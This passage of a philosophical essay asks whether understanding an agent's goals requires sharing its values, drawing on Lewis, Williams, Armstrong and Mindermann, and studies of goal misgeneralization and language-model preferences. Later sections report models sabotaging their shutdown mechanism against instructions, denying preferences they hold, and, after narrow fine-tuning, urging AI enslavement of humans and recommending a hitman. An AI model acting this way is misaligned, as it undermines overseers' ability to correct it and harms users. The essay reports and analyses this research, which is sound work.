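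Lewis's remedy is that some things are more natural objects of thought than others. In one standard version of his example, something is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Green things resemble one another in a way that grue things need not, so on Lewis's view, if someone's behaviour fits a belief about green and a belief about grue equally well, the belief is about green. Lewis also discusses "quaddition", which matches addition for small numbers but gives the answer 5 whenever any of the numbers is above some limit. A schoolboy who has never met numbers that large has done nothing to show that he is adding rather than quadding, but Lewis thinks he is adding, because addition is the more natural interpretation and therefore the default. Someone could still quadd, but they would have to do it deliberately.

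If we presume that an agent has the more natural of two desires that fit its behaviour, we should interpret a paperclip-making machine as wanting paperclips, rather than wanting paperclips with a ninefold bonus on days when a lorry goes north. If the machine started bribing the driver to go north, that evidence would outweigh the presumption.

Lewis holds that naturalness is an objective fact about the world and doesn't depend on which properties interest people, so it doesn't favour human tastes. Like the limit in Hurley's fruit example, the rule excludes goals that depend on strange categories but allows a simple goal that no human has. It would count against the sorter with its moss and bicycle bell.

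However, Lewis also keeps his principle of charity, which applies to a person's basic values as well as their beliefs. His account might therefore still assume shared values.

Williams (2021), in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, takes up this part of Lewis's view. He holds that the correct interpretation of an agent is the one that makes it most rational, and not merely consistent, given what it perceives and what it is disposed to do. Pautz, in *The Metaphysics of Representation, by J. Robert G. Williams*, explains that Williams distinguishes *structural* rationality, which includes having consistent beliefs and taking the means to one's ends, from *substantive* rationality, which is responding to the reasons one has.

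Pautz illustrates the difference with Sally, an ancestor of ours without language. An enemy throws a rock at her and she steps out of its path. The obvious explanation is that she sees it coming and doesn't want it to hurt her. But perhaps she believes that the rock is flying away from her, wants it to hit her, and thinks that stepping aside will magically make it turn round. These attitudes are structurally rational, since stepping aside would be right if the beliefs were true. Williams rejects this interpretation because Sally has good reason to believe that the rock is coming towards her and to want to avoid pain.

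An interpreter can identify Sally's goal by assuming only that she believes what she has reason to believe. She can see the rock getting bigger, and nothing in her experience suggests that rocks change course when people step aside, so she believes that it will hit her if she stays put and miss her if she moves. Given that belief, stepping aside makes sense only if she wants the rock to miss. The interpreter therefore discovers this desire rather than assuming it. Suppose Sally had a brother who could see equally well and kept stepping in front of rocks. The same method would show that he wanted them to hit him, whereas an interpreter who insisted that he shared her dislike of pain would have to conclude that he couldn't see the rocks or was very unlucky.

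Chalmers has suggested that what Sally perceives might be enough to rule out the strange interpretations, without assuming substantive rationality. For example, her ideas about space might get their content from her perceptions of space. Williams (2021) doubts this in *Reply to Critics*. We can invent a spatial relation that matches the ordinary one everywhere Sally and her ancestors have been and differs only further away. Both relations would have caused the same perceptions. If this is right, an interpreter also needs an assumption about how Sally goes from what she has perceived to what she hasn't. But this assumption is about how to form beliefs, so a paperclip maximizer could satisfy it as easily as Sally.

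Pautz notes that Williams says much less about reasons for desire than about reasons for belief, and leaves it unclear what makes some final desires reasonable and others not. He suggests that feelings might help here, since being in pain may simply give someone a reason to want it to stop. We couldn't use this to work out what a machine without feelings ought to want. Williams says that to interpret an alien mind we would need either an account of *alien* rationality or a theory of rationality that presupposes nothing about human minds, and that nobody has either. His view therefore doesn't imply that every agent shares human final goals.

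Some desires would remain hidden even from an interpreter who knew everything the machine believed. For example, the machine might wish that a planet it couldn't reach had one more moon. Nothing it did would show this, so a cautious interpreter wouldn't attribute the wish to it. But if the machine became able to reach the planet, it would try to add a moon.

### Trading goals against rationality

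So far the interpreter has assumed that agents are fairly good at getting what they want. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what happens if she drops this assumption. Their practical problem was how an AI could learn what people want by watching them, given that people often make mistakes.

They call the full specification of what an agent would do in every situation its *policy*. A *reward function*, R, represents the agent's goal by giving a score to each action in each situation. A *planner*, p, turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all the agent's biases and blunders. If π is the agent's policy, an interpreter is looking for a planner and a reward function such that:

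p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, there is a planner that produces π when given that reward function. One such planner always produces π, whatever the reward function.

Suppose the steel-eating machine finds the front gate locked. If it gives up, it will make no paperclips, and if it goes round the back, it will make 500. It goes round the back, which fits at least three explanations:

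- It is rational and wants paperclips. It scores the plans at 0 and 500 and picks the highest score.
- It is *anti-rational* and wants there to be as few paperclips as possible. It scores the plans at 0 and −500 and picks the lowest score, which is the worst plan by its own standards.
- It has no goal. Going round the back when the front gate is locked is a reflex, like a knee jerking.

The anti-rational explanation is available for every agent. Write −p for the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then:

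(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Reversing both an agent's goal and its skill at pursuing that goal leaves its behavior unchanged, so an agent that is perfectly bad at avoiding paperclips behaves exactly like one that is perfectly good at making them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the interpreter already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, so more observation can't show which goal it has.

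When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce it. By this measure, no explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself, because anyone who has the planner and the reward function can work out the policy from them. The reflex explanation is the policy plus a note that there is no goal, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The anti-rational explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer than the rational one. Taking the programs' running time into account doesn't help identify the goal either.

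For human beings, Occam's razor may even favour the wrong explanation. A sensible account of what somebody wants has to include which of their choices are mistakes and how large those mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for things. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of these people would have to include its exact size in each case. The reflex explanation predicts the same purchases but is shorter, because it doesn't have to include how much the chocolate was really worth to anyone.

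Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last claim but don't prove it, partly because nobody has a formal definition of a sensible account. Their proof that simplicity fails also assumes a reasonable programming language, because one could design a language in which the right explanation is a single symbol.

A steel-eating machine with a simple goal and few biases is easier to interpret than a person. The shortest description of its policy is probably something like "find the plan that makes the most paperclips and carry it out". Anyone who explained its behaviour as only a reflex would have to describe a reflex that searches for ways to make paperclips, or else give a very long list of its responses to gates, bridges and furnaces.

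People seem to know what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what goals others are likely to have and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they think nobody could learn from observation alone. Interpreters who share these assumptions with each other needn't share the goals of the person they are interpreting. A detective and a judge, for example, can agree that a burglar was after the jewels even though neither of them would steal any. The conclusion therefore doesn't show that identifying someone's goals requires sharing them, though a follower of Davidson might read it that way.

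An interpreter can reject the anti-rational explanation by assuming only that agents tend to bring about what they want. Davidson, Dennett and Lewis all rely on something like this. However, that assumption doesn't exclude every silly explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a reward function that gives an agent one point whenever it takes the action its policy specifies. An agent with this goal is perfectly rational, since it scores a point with every move. Dennett rejected a similar goal for a lectern, and his reason applies here too, because nobody could use the goal to predict anything without already knowing the policy.

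### Comparing an agent with a device

The reflex explanation deserves more attention, because for many things it is correct. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, propose a statistical way to decide when it is. A *device*, in their terms, follows rules for responding to its inputs, and an *agent* chooses actions that serve a goal. They begin with a large set of device hypotheses and a set of agent hypotheses, and give each set a probability of one half. Then they work out how likely the observed behaviour would be if the system were a device (D) and how likely if it were an agent (G). By Bayes' rule:

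P(agent, given the behaviour) = G / (G + D)

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device hypotheses, the triangle's next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it, which still allows about 10^14 sets of rules. Under the agent hypotheses, the triangle is trying to reach one of the balloons, though it might make some wrong moves.

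When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were more than 200 million to one that it was a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they were about 940 to one that it was an agent. Even when it took an inefficient path to the blue balloon in one test, using 66 steps instead of the 36 it needed, the odds were nearly 100,000 to one in favour of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach by following simple rules. When the triangle moved at random, neither kind of hypothesis predicted its path well, and the method gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device.

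On a view close to Dennett's, a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal is simpler than describing its mechanism and still predicts its behavior. This answers the objection that a system can't have a goal if it only reacts. The Go program AlphaGo contains a neural network that can play well by reacting to each position without searching ahead. A list of the network's connections would be enormous and seem arbitrary, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts much of what it does. A thermostat is a borderline case because "turn on the heating when it is cold" and "keep the room warm" are about equally simple.

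None of this requires the observer to share the system's goals. Orseau and colleagues presumably didn't care whether the triangle reached the magenta balloon. But they chose the list of possible goals in advance, so the method couldn't have identified a goal that wasn't on the list, whatever path the triangle took. If the triangle had been trying to stay as far as possible from all the balloons, the method would have classified it as a device or a clumsy agent. The agent hypotheses also left out anti-rational planners, which carefully pick the worst move.

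The results depend on how much freedom the agent hypotheses have. In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The method favoured a device if agents could never change their goals, but overwhelmingly favoured an agent when Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes. To avoid choosing a list of goals, an observer could consider every goal that a computer could represent and give more weight to the simpler ones. But if she also considers every possible device and ignores how long each would take to run, some devices will be programs that imitate agents. Describing an agent as a device will then add only a fixed amount of length to the description, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting computing time, which would weigh against such imitations.

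The observer therefore has to be able to *think* of a system's goal, or at least of a method for generating it. This limits which goals an observer can identify, as the sorter example shows, but people can think of many goals that they would never adopt.

### Looking inside

All these puzzles arise for an interpreter who sees only what a system does. Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Davidson and Lewis disagree about whether the interpreter has to be limited to this evidence. Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour and its history and surroundings, whereas Lewis's starts with all the physical facts about Karl, including what happens in his brain. Chalmers adds a version for computers, in which the interpreter must work out the system's beliefs and goals from its program, current state and surroundings. This evidence is much easier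 to get for an AI than for Karl, since engineers can record everything that happens inside an AI.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where assuming shared values helps. Alice is playing poker against Bob, and only one pair of cards would let him beat her hand, but he has been betting confidently. She calls, so they have to show their cards. Perhaps she wants money and thinks Bob is unlikely to have that pair. Or perhaps she is in love with him, wants to flatter him by letting him win, and thinks from his manner that he will. Either of these opposite goals would lead her to call.

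If Alice were a computer program, an engineer could read her code. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is more than half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if the chance is less than half. The engineer could see which version is running, even when both would make the same move.

She can't rely on the programmer's variable names, but she can experiment. Chalmers describes two common ideas about what gives an inner state its content. One is the *information* it carries, or what it correlates with, and the other is its *use*, or what it causes. To test the first, the engineer could change the cards while keeping Bob's behaviour the same and see whether the estimate changed. To test the second, she could alter the estimate directly and see whether Alice still called. Researchers already run similar experiments on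 real AI systems.

But reading the program isn't always enough to identify a goal. Suppose the program calls when it estimates that Alice will probably lose. Alice may want Bob to win, or she may want money and be anti-rational, acting against her own goal. The engineer can find the line that compares her chance of winning with one half, but no line shows whether the program is succeeding or failing.

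A navigation program estimates how many minutes each route will take and picks the route with the lowest number. Nobody thinks it is trying to make journeys as long as possible and failing. If we describe it as having a goal at all, the goal is whatever its choices tend to bring about, regardless of whether it looks for the highest or lowest number. An interpreter can treat Alice's program in the same way. She has to assume that goals guide choices, but this is part of what we mean by a goal, and it is true whether the goal is to flatter Bob or to take his money.

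Evidence about a system's inner workings is most useful for testing the explanation that its behaviour is mere reflex. Philosophers discuss an imaginary robot called Blockhead, which has exactly the same dispositions as a person but looks up every response in a gigantic table. Pautz and Williams both deny that it has beliefs or desires, and Williams says that a version of it with conscious experiences would still be "as dumb as a toaster." Someone who saw only its behaviour couldn't tell it from the person, but opening it would reveal the table rather than a planner.

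It is harder to say what an interpreter should expect to find. Williams once required each belief to correspond to a separate inner state. Pautz objected that this would rule out a creature whose brain was a neural network without a separate state for each belief. Williams accepted the objection and now thinks the right way to interpret a creature depends on how its kind of mind works, since octopuses, aliens and future AI systems may not be organized as people are.

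The mechanic might also be able to tell the steel-eating machine from its twin by looking inside, but this can distinguish a belief from a desire only if the system keeps them separate. If the machine stores a number for each yard that moves towards 0.5 as the deliveries come in, and uses the same number to decide where to leave its trailer, that number is probably its estimate of where the lorry will go. But the machine might store only the products of probability and value, 3 for going north and 2 for going south, and adjust them by trial and error. It would then have no separate probability or value for her to find, and there might be no fact about which combination it had.

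Davidson would add that an interpreter who has read the program still has to use her own norms. But the norms used in all these cases concern how agents learn from evidence, how their goals guide their choices and which categories are too strange to think about, not what an agent should ultimately want.

Assuming shared values is still a good way to guess what *people* want. A householder can safely suppose that a burglar would rather not be bitten by her dog, because burglars have bodies like hers. She has no such reason to assume that a machine shares her values. Suppose the steel-eating machine has melted every bridge in town except an old footbridge that the residents love, because its steel detector doesn't work through the footbridge's thick paint. Someone who assumed that the machine shared the residents' values might conclude that it spared the footbridge because it loved it too.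 The mechanic could find the actual cause by examining the detector.

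## What current AI systems show

People can misjudge what an AI system is pursuing if they look only at how it behaves in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a neural network trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and finishes by touching a coin. The agent received 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied, but the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. After training, the agent reached the coin reliably, so it seemed to want coins. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging the obstacles.

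In goal misgeneralization, an AI system keeps its skills in a new situation but seems to use them for a goal other than the one its trainers rewarded.

The agent's behaviour fits at least two goals, moving right and reaching the wall where the coin used to be. To distinguish them, Langosco and colleagues built levels in which the character could pass through the wall. The agent ran straight through all 114 times it got there, which fits the goal of moving right but not that of reaching the wall. They also found that the agent was much more likely to go for the coin if just 2 per cent of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level was enough.

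The observers needed the concepts of a coin, a wall and moving right, and a short list of goals to test. They did not need to assume that the agent shared their values, and an observer who assumed that it liked coins would have mispredicted its behavior.

It is less clear that the agent had a goal at all. *CoinRun* (2023) compared a similar agent with a program that ran and jumped to the right at random, ignoring what was on the screen. The agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and the program in 55.50 per cent, and the small difference may only mean that the agent had learned to avoid monsters and lava. The agent sometimes got stuck jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. As with the thermostat, "keep going right" is about as simple a description as "it wants to be on the right". Langosco and colleagues have a formal test for choosing between such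 descriptions, taken from Orseau's comparison of agents and devices, but they applied it only to a small grid because the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

Another of their experiments is harder to explain as a reflex. An agent in a maze got points for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good strategy. Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying. The agent had apparently come to pursue keys as an end, though they were useful only as a means of opening chests. Observers could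 recognize this goal without sharing it.

The CoinRun network also shows how looking inside a system can mislead. One part, the critic, learned to estimate future points, and another, the actor, learned to choose moves. The critic's estimate was highest beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. Someone who assumed that the critic held the goal would have expected the character to stop at the wall, but the actor's moves took it through.

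Davidson would say that neither agent wanted anything, because neither could speak and each had at most a few states that could count as attitudes.

### Preferences that language models state

Researchers can ask language models what they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven recent models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or in another. For each model and subject, they fitted a single ranking of the outcomes to some of the choices. On average, this ranking predicted the remaining choices correctly 94.4 per cent of the time.

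Their method comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who gave 23 models choices among 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The model had to answer "A" or "B", and they asked each question in both orders. Their analysis treats the value of an outcome as varying a little from one occasion to the next, with an average μ and a variance σ². The probability that the model picks x over y is then:

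P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which maps zero to a probability of one half and larger numbers to probabilities closer to one. If x is worth 1 more than y on average and each variance is 0.5, the model should pick x about 84 per cent of the time. The better this formula fits a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more coherent. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a preference cycle like the scatterer's spoon, brick and glove.

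Some of the preferences were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives in each option to calculate how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, traded roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

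The method assumes that preferences are fairly consistent but not that they are good, so it can find preferences that its users reject. A follower of Davidson could reply that even a model that trades ten lives for one treats all eleven as worth saving, so the disagreement makes sense against a background of agreement. The method couldn't have found a preference that people can't describe, because people chose and worded the outcomes.

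#### Whether the preferences are stable

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the comparison between countries with GPT-4o but let it answer "No preference". It chose that answer for every pair of countries. When they removed the neutral option, it again favoured some countries over others. In another experiment, reversing the order of the answers to a survey question often changed a model's responses by more than the typical difference between countries in human surveys.

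GPT-4o's neutral answers don't quite show that it was indifferent. A guest who says he has no preference between tea and coffee may still take coffee every time his host makes him choose. If he were indifferent, we would expect him to take each about half the time. But a slight tendency that appears only when a model can't give the neutral answer is weak evidence of a value that would guide its behavior elsewhere.

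Rewording doesn't explain all the inconsistency. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested seven models while controlling for the wording, order and labels of the options. In one task, a moral dilemma about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

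Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test than counting cycles. If a model has a single ranking with ordinary random noise, and it picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 80 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. In nearly every case, the models broke this rule too often for chance to explain. The researchers could often predict a model's choices better by supposing that it switched between several rankings, each of them consistent. They suggest that this happens because models learn from millions of writers with incompatible values. But the models were also inconsistent about the populations of American cities, so the problem isn't limited to values.

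An interpreter could treat such a model as several agents with different values, or as one agent that hasn't made up its mind. Davidson allows some inconsistency if most of a person's attitudes make sense, and many of these choices do. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) likewise found that models rarely chose in cycles when the choices were economic, and that every model in its sample was averse to risk. The paper distinguishes this coherence from being unaffected by irrelevant features.

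#### Whether the preferences guide anything else

A goal should affect what a system does as well as how it answers questions about that goal. Zhou and Ackerman asked their seven models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. They told each model that if its work won a competition, the sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model had ranked high and sometimes one it had ranked low. Other models judged the work without being told which kind of outcome it would fund.

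Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because work written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8 per cent of its comparisons. They also took the sponsor into account, since their work got worse when the sponsor would fund something harmful.

Perhaps the models didn't believe the sponsor was real, or had learned to do every legitimate task equally well whatever their preferences. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences did predict their advice about donations and which requests they refused. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose their highest-ranked outcome more than 60 per cent of the time in free-form answers, for example about which painting they would save from a fire. So the rankings predict some of what models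 say, but there is much less evidence that they affect everything a model does, as the steel-eating machine's goal does.

#### The wish to survive

Some researchers have attributed a more familiar goal, self-preservation, to language models. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models sabotaged the mechanism that would shut them down, even when they were instructed to allow it. A later investigation traced much of this behaviour to ambiguous instructions and to the models' tendency to finish their assigned task. Gupta and colleagues leave open whether a model could want to survive, but say that the evidence hasn't yet separated that explanation from the simpler ones. People naturally see the behaviour as self-preservation because they want to go on living themselves, but the presumption that a system values what people value seems to have been a poor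 guide here.

### Narrow training that produces human vices

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, November 2026) is the broadest of the recent tests of emergent misalignment. This effect occurs when a language model is trained further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong medical advice, and starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects too. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on thirteen such sets, then tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, abuse, discrimination and hostility to humanity. They left out questions on the subject of the training.

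They measured how much of the remaining room for bad behaviour each model had used up:

Shift = (rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A model whose rate of misbehaviour rose from 20 to 60 per cent of its answers would score 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80. The average shift was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, though some of that may reflect a loss of ability. It was 0.079 for the more recent Gemma-4-31B and only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Qwen's low score may not mean that it is especially well behaved, because the training method reached only part of its unusual network. Models that Domingues and colleagues trained on the same questions with good answers showed almost no shift.

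Researchers first found the effect with computer code. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Nature*, trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw the user hadn't requested. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none before the training. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50 per cent. GPT-4o said that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and advised a user who was fed up with her husband to consider hiring a hitman.

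Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. They note that Betley's team picked the eight questions for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6 per cent on a larger set fixed in advance. They could usually avoid the effect by stopping the training early. Betley and colleagues doubt that this works, because the two kinds of learning were harder to separate in their own tests. Gupta and colleagues rescored one set of answers with different judging rules and got rates from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent.

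People easily recognize what these models do. Schreiber and Goldstein asked models to complete a sentence about what they would do if someone betrayed their trust. A model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship, while the same model trained on insecure code described taking revenge by hunting the person down with a gun and making them beg for their life.

The training seems to have this effect because of what the examples mean to people. When Betley and colleagues used the same insecure code but had the user ask for it, for instance to teach a class, the broad misbehaviour didn't appear. They suggest that the model responds to the apparent intention behind the code. Someone who secretly plants flaws in a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways, and a model trained on many descriptions of malicious people can imitate those other behaviours too. In another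 experiment, training on lists of numbers also produced broad misbehaviour. The lists often included 666 and 911, which are sinister only to someone who knows what people associate with them.

Domingues and colleagues describe this as one of several competing explanations. Others are that the training strengthens a villainous persona latent in the model, or that the cause lies in the training process itself.

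Judges need human standards to decide that an answer is cruel, but they don't have to assume that the model shares those standards, because they are looking for answers that violate them. It also isn't clear that the judges have found a goal, since the models seem to have acquired a bad character more than a plan. Betley and colleagues call the behaviour "non-goal-directed", because praising Nazis and recommending a hitman don't lead to any one outcome.

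Domingues and colleagues looked for eight vices that already have names, and they left out any answer that the judges found incoherent. Their tests could hardly have shown models going wrong in ways that people don't understand, so the absence of such cases gives little support to Davidson's view. In Qwen3-8B, the proportion of coherent answers fell by about 26 percentage points after training. Most of the discarded answers were probably just broken, but the procedure would also have excluded any that made sense by standards no human shares.

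### Language agents and Davidson's conditions

A language model that only answers questions has few chances to pursue anything. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini therefore discuss *language agents* in *AI Wellbeing*, meaning programs that combine a language model with a memory, observations and plans. Their main example is a simulated town called Smallville. Each resident has a file in plain English that begins by describing its job, relationships and goals. The program adds the resident's observations to the file, and the language model picks out the memories that matter, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day.

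One resident's description said that it wanted to hold a Valentine's Day party. It invited others around the town, asked what they would like to do, and worked their suggestions into the plan. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that it would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning the party. They conclude that most leading theories of belief and desire imply that the resident has both. On Dennett's view, it is enough that the resident behaves as if it has them. A rival view holds that beliefs and desires are inner representations with the right effects. The resident satisfies this view too, since the sentences in its file have meanings and help cause its behavior. The main exceptions are theories that require conscious experience or a mind organized like a human one.

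The sentence about the party affects what the resident does, unlike the note taped inside the steel-eating machine's casing. But it may be unclear whose desire this is. The language model could write an equally good plan for a resident who hated parties, so perhaps it is only working out what such a character would do. Someone could answer that the desire belongs to the whole program, including the file, just as a person's desire belongs to the whole person rather than to the part of the brain that makes plans.

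Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also say that every viable interpretivist theory counts language agents as having beliefs and desires, and they name Davidson as an interpretivist. Their conclusion is too hasty, because Davidson requires more than behaviour that fits a pattern.

#### Many connected attitudes

Davidson's flight computer didn't know that a flight left Turin on Tuesday because it had no idea what Turin or Tuesday was. A current language model can answer endless questions about both, so it comes much closer to having the background he wanted. It is less clear how consistent its answers are. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers altered a model called GPT-J so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome. Yet it didn't complete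 the phrase "Rome has a tower called" with the Eiffel Tower, as a person who believed the tower was in Rome normally would. GPT-J is an old model, but similar experiments could test whether newer ones have beliefs that are connected in the way Davidson requires.

Desires are less well connected to the rest of the system. The desires of a simulated Smallville resident don't obviously fade as a person's do. The resident's program can revise its plans, but its original goals stay in the file unless something rewrites them. And if the preferences that Zhou and Ackerman measured really don't affect how hard a model works, they lack one of the most familiar effects of human desires, which is that people work harder for what they want.

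#### Contact with the world

Dogs affect a model trained only on text indirectly, through the people who wrote about them. People learn many words this way too, and few who talk about quarks have done an experiment on one. But Davidson thinks a simple word such as "dog" gets its meaning from encounters with dogs. Models that take images as well as text have some contact of this kind, and *AI Wellbeing* mentions PaLM-E, a 2023 Google system that connected a language model to a mobile robot. Davidson's interrogator could stand beside such a robot and check its words against the objects in front of them both.

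Smallville's residents meet this condition less well. They perceive their town only as sentences, so if their word "party" refers to parties at all, it does so because of the text the language model learned from.

#### A history of learning

On Davidson's account, the swamp creature had no thoughts because it had no past. A language model's past is its training, which changed it gradually using billions of sentences and often, later, human ratings. Even a fresh copy of a model on a new computer differs from the swamp creature, because its states trace back through the original to that training.

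Davidson also requires a history in which a creature and its companions react to the same things and correct each other. When a model calls a wolf in a photograph a dog, and changes its answer after a person corrects it, the exchange looks much like this. Most training on text does not resemble this, because the writers never see the model or react to it. A robot that learned its words from people while handling objects with them would be a much better candidate for meeting Davidson's requirement than a model trained only on text.

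### Systems that did not learn from people

The systems that come closest to meeting Davidson's conditions learned from people, so they are poor evidence about whether *every* agent must share human values. If a language model shares some, the simplest explanation is that it got them from human writing. Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences of different models become more alike as the models become more capable. They suspect that this happens because the models learn from much the same text, so the finding may not support Davidson's view that thinkers who understand enough will agree.

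The CoinRun agent learned nothing from human writing, and it appeared to have a goal that hardly any person has. But it was so simple that a follower of Davidson can easily deny that it had goals. To be evidence against Davidson's view, a system would have to be complex enough to count as a thinker by his other standards, without having taken its values from people.

Researchers could try to build an agent that does not share human values by training several agents together in a simulated world, without any human text, and rewarding them for different things. Some would get points for keeping warm and others for stacking blue objects. A third group's points would depend on a category that people have no word for. The agents would have to cooperate, which would give them a reason to develop their own signals and correct one another's mistakes. For comparison, the world should also contain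 devices that follow fixed rules.

Two teams of interpreters who hadn't seen the scoring rules would then try to work out what the agents wanted and what their signals meant. One team would assume that the agents valued things much as people do, unless the evidence ruled it out. The other would assume only that the agents learned from evidence and chose sensible ways to get what they wanted. Both teams would predict what the agents would do in unfamiliar surroundings. The accuracy of those predictions would be a better check on their interpretations than the scoring rules, because experiments with CoinRun showed that an agent can learn a different goal from the one its trainers reward.

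A third team could look inside the agents. Chalmers proposes a "thought logger", a program that would list a system's beliefs and goals as they changed. Nobody has a general one yet. Existing methods mostly search for beliefs that researchers specified beforehand, so they would miss a goal nobody had thought of. Chalmers suggests that a logger might need new notation for thoughts that human languages can't express. This notation would be most useful for the third group of agents.

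If interpretation requires shared values, both teams of interpreters should understand the agents that keep warm much better than the ones that stack blue objects. If it requires only shared norms of reasoning, the second team should understand both kinds about equally well. Davidson could say that predicting where an agent will go isn't the same as understanding it. But if the second team used the agents' own signals to tell a stacker that there was a blue object behind the hill, and the stacker went to look, it would be hard to deny that they had understood each other, though none of the interpreters cared about stacking anything.
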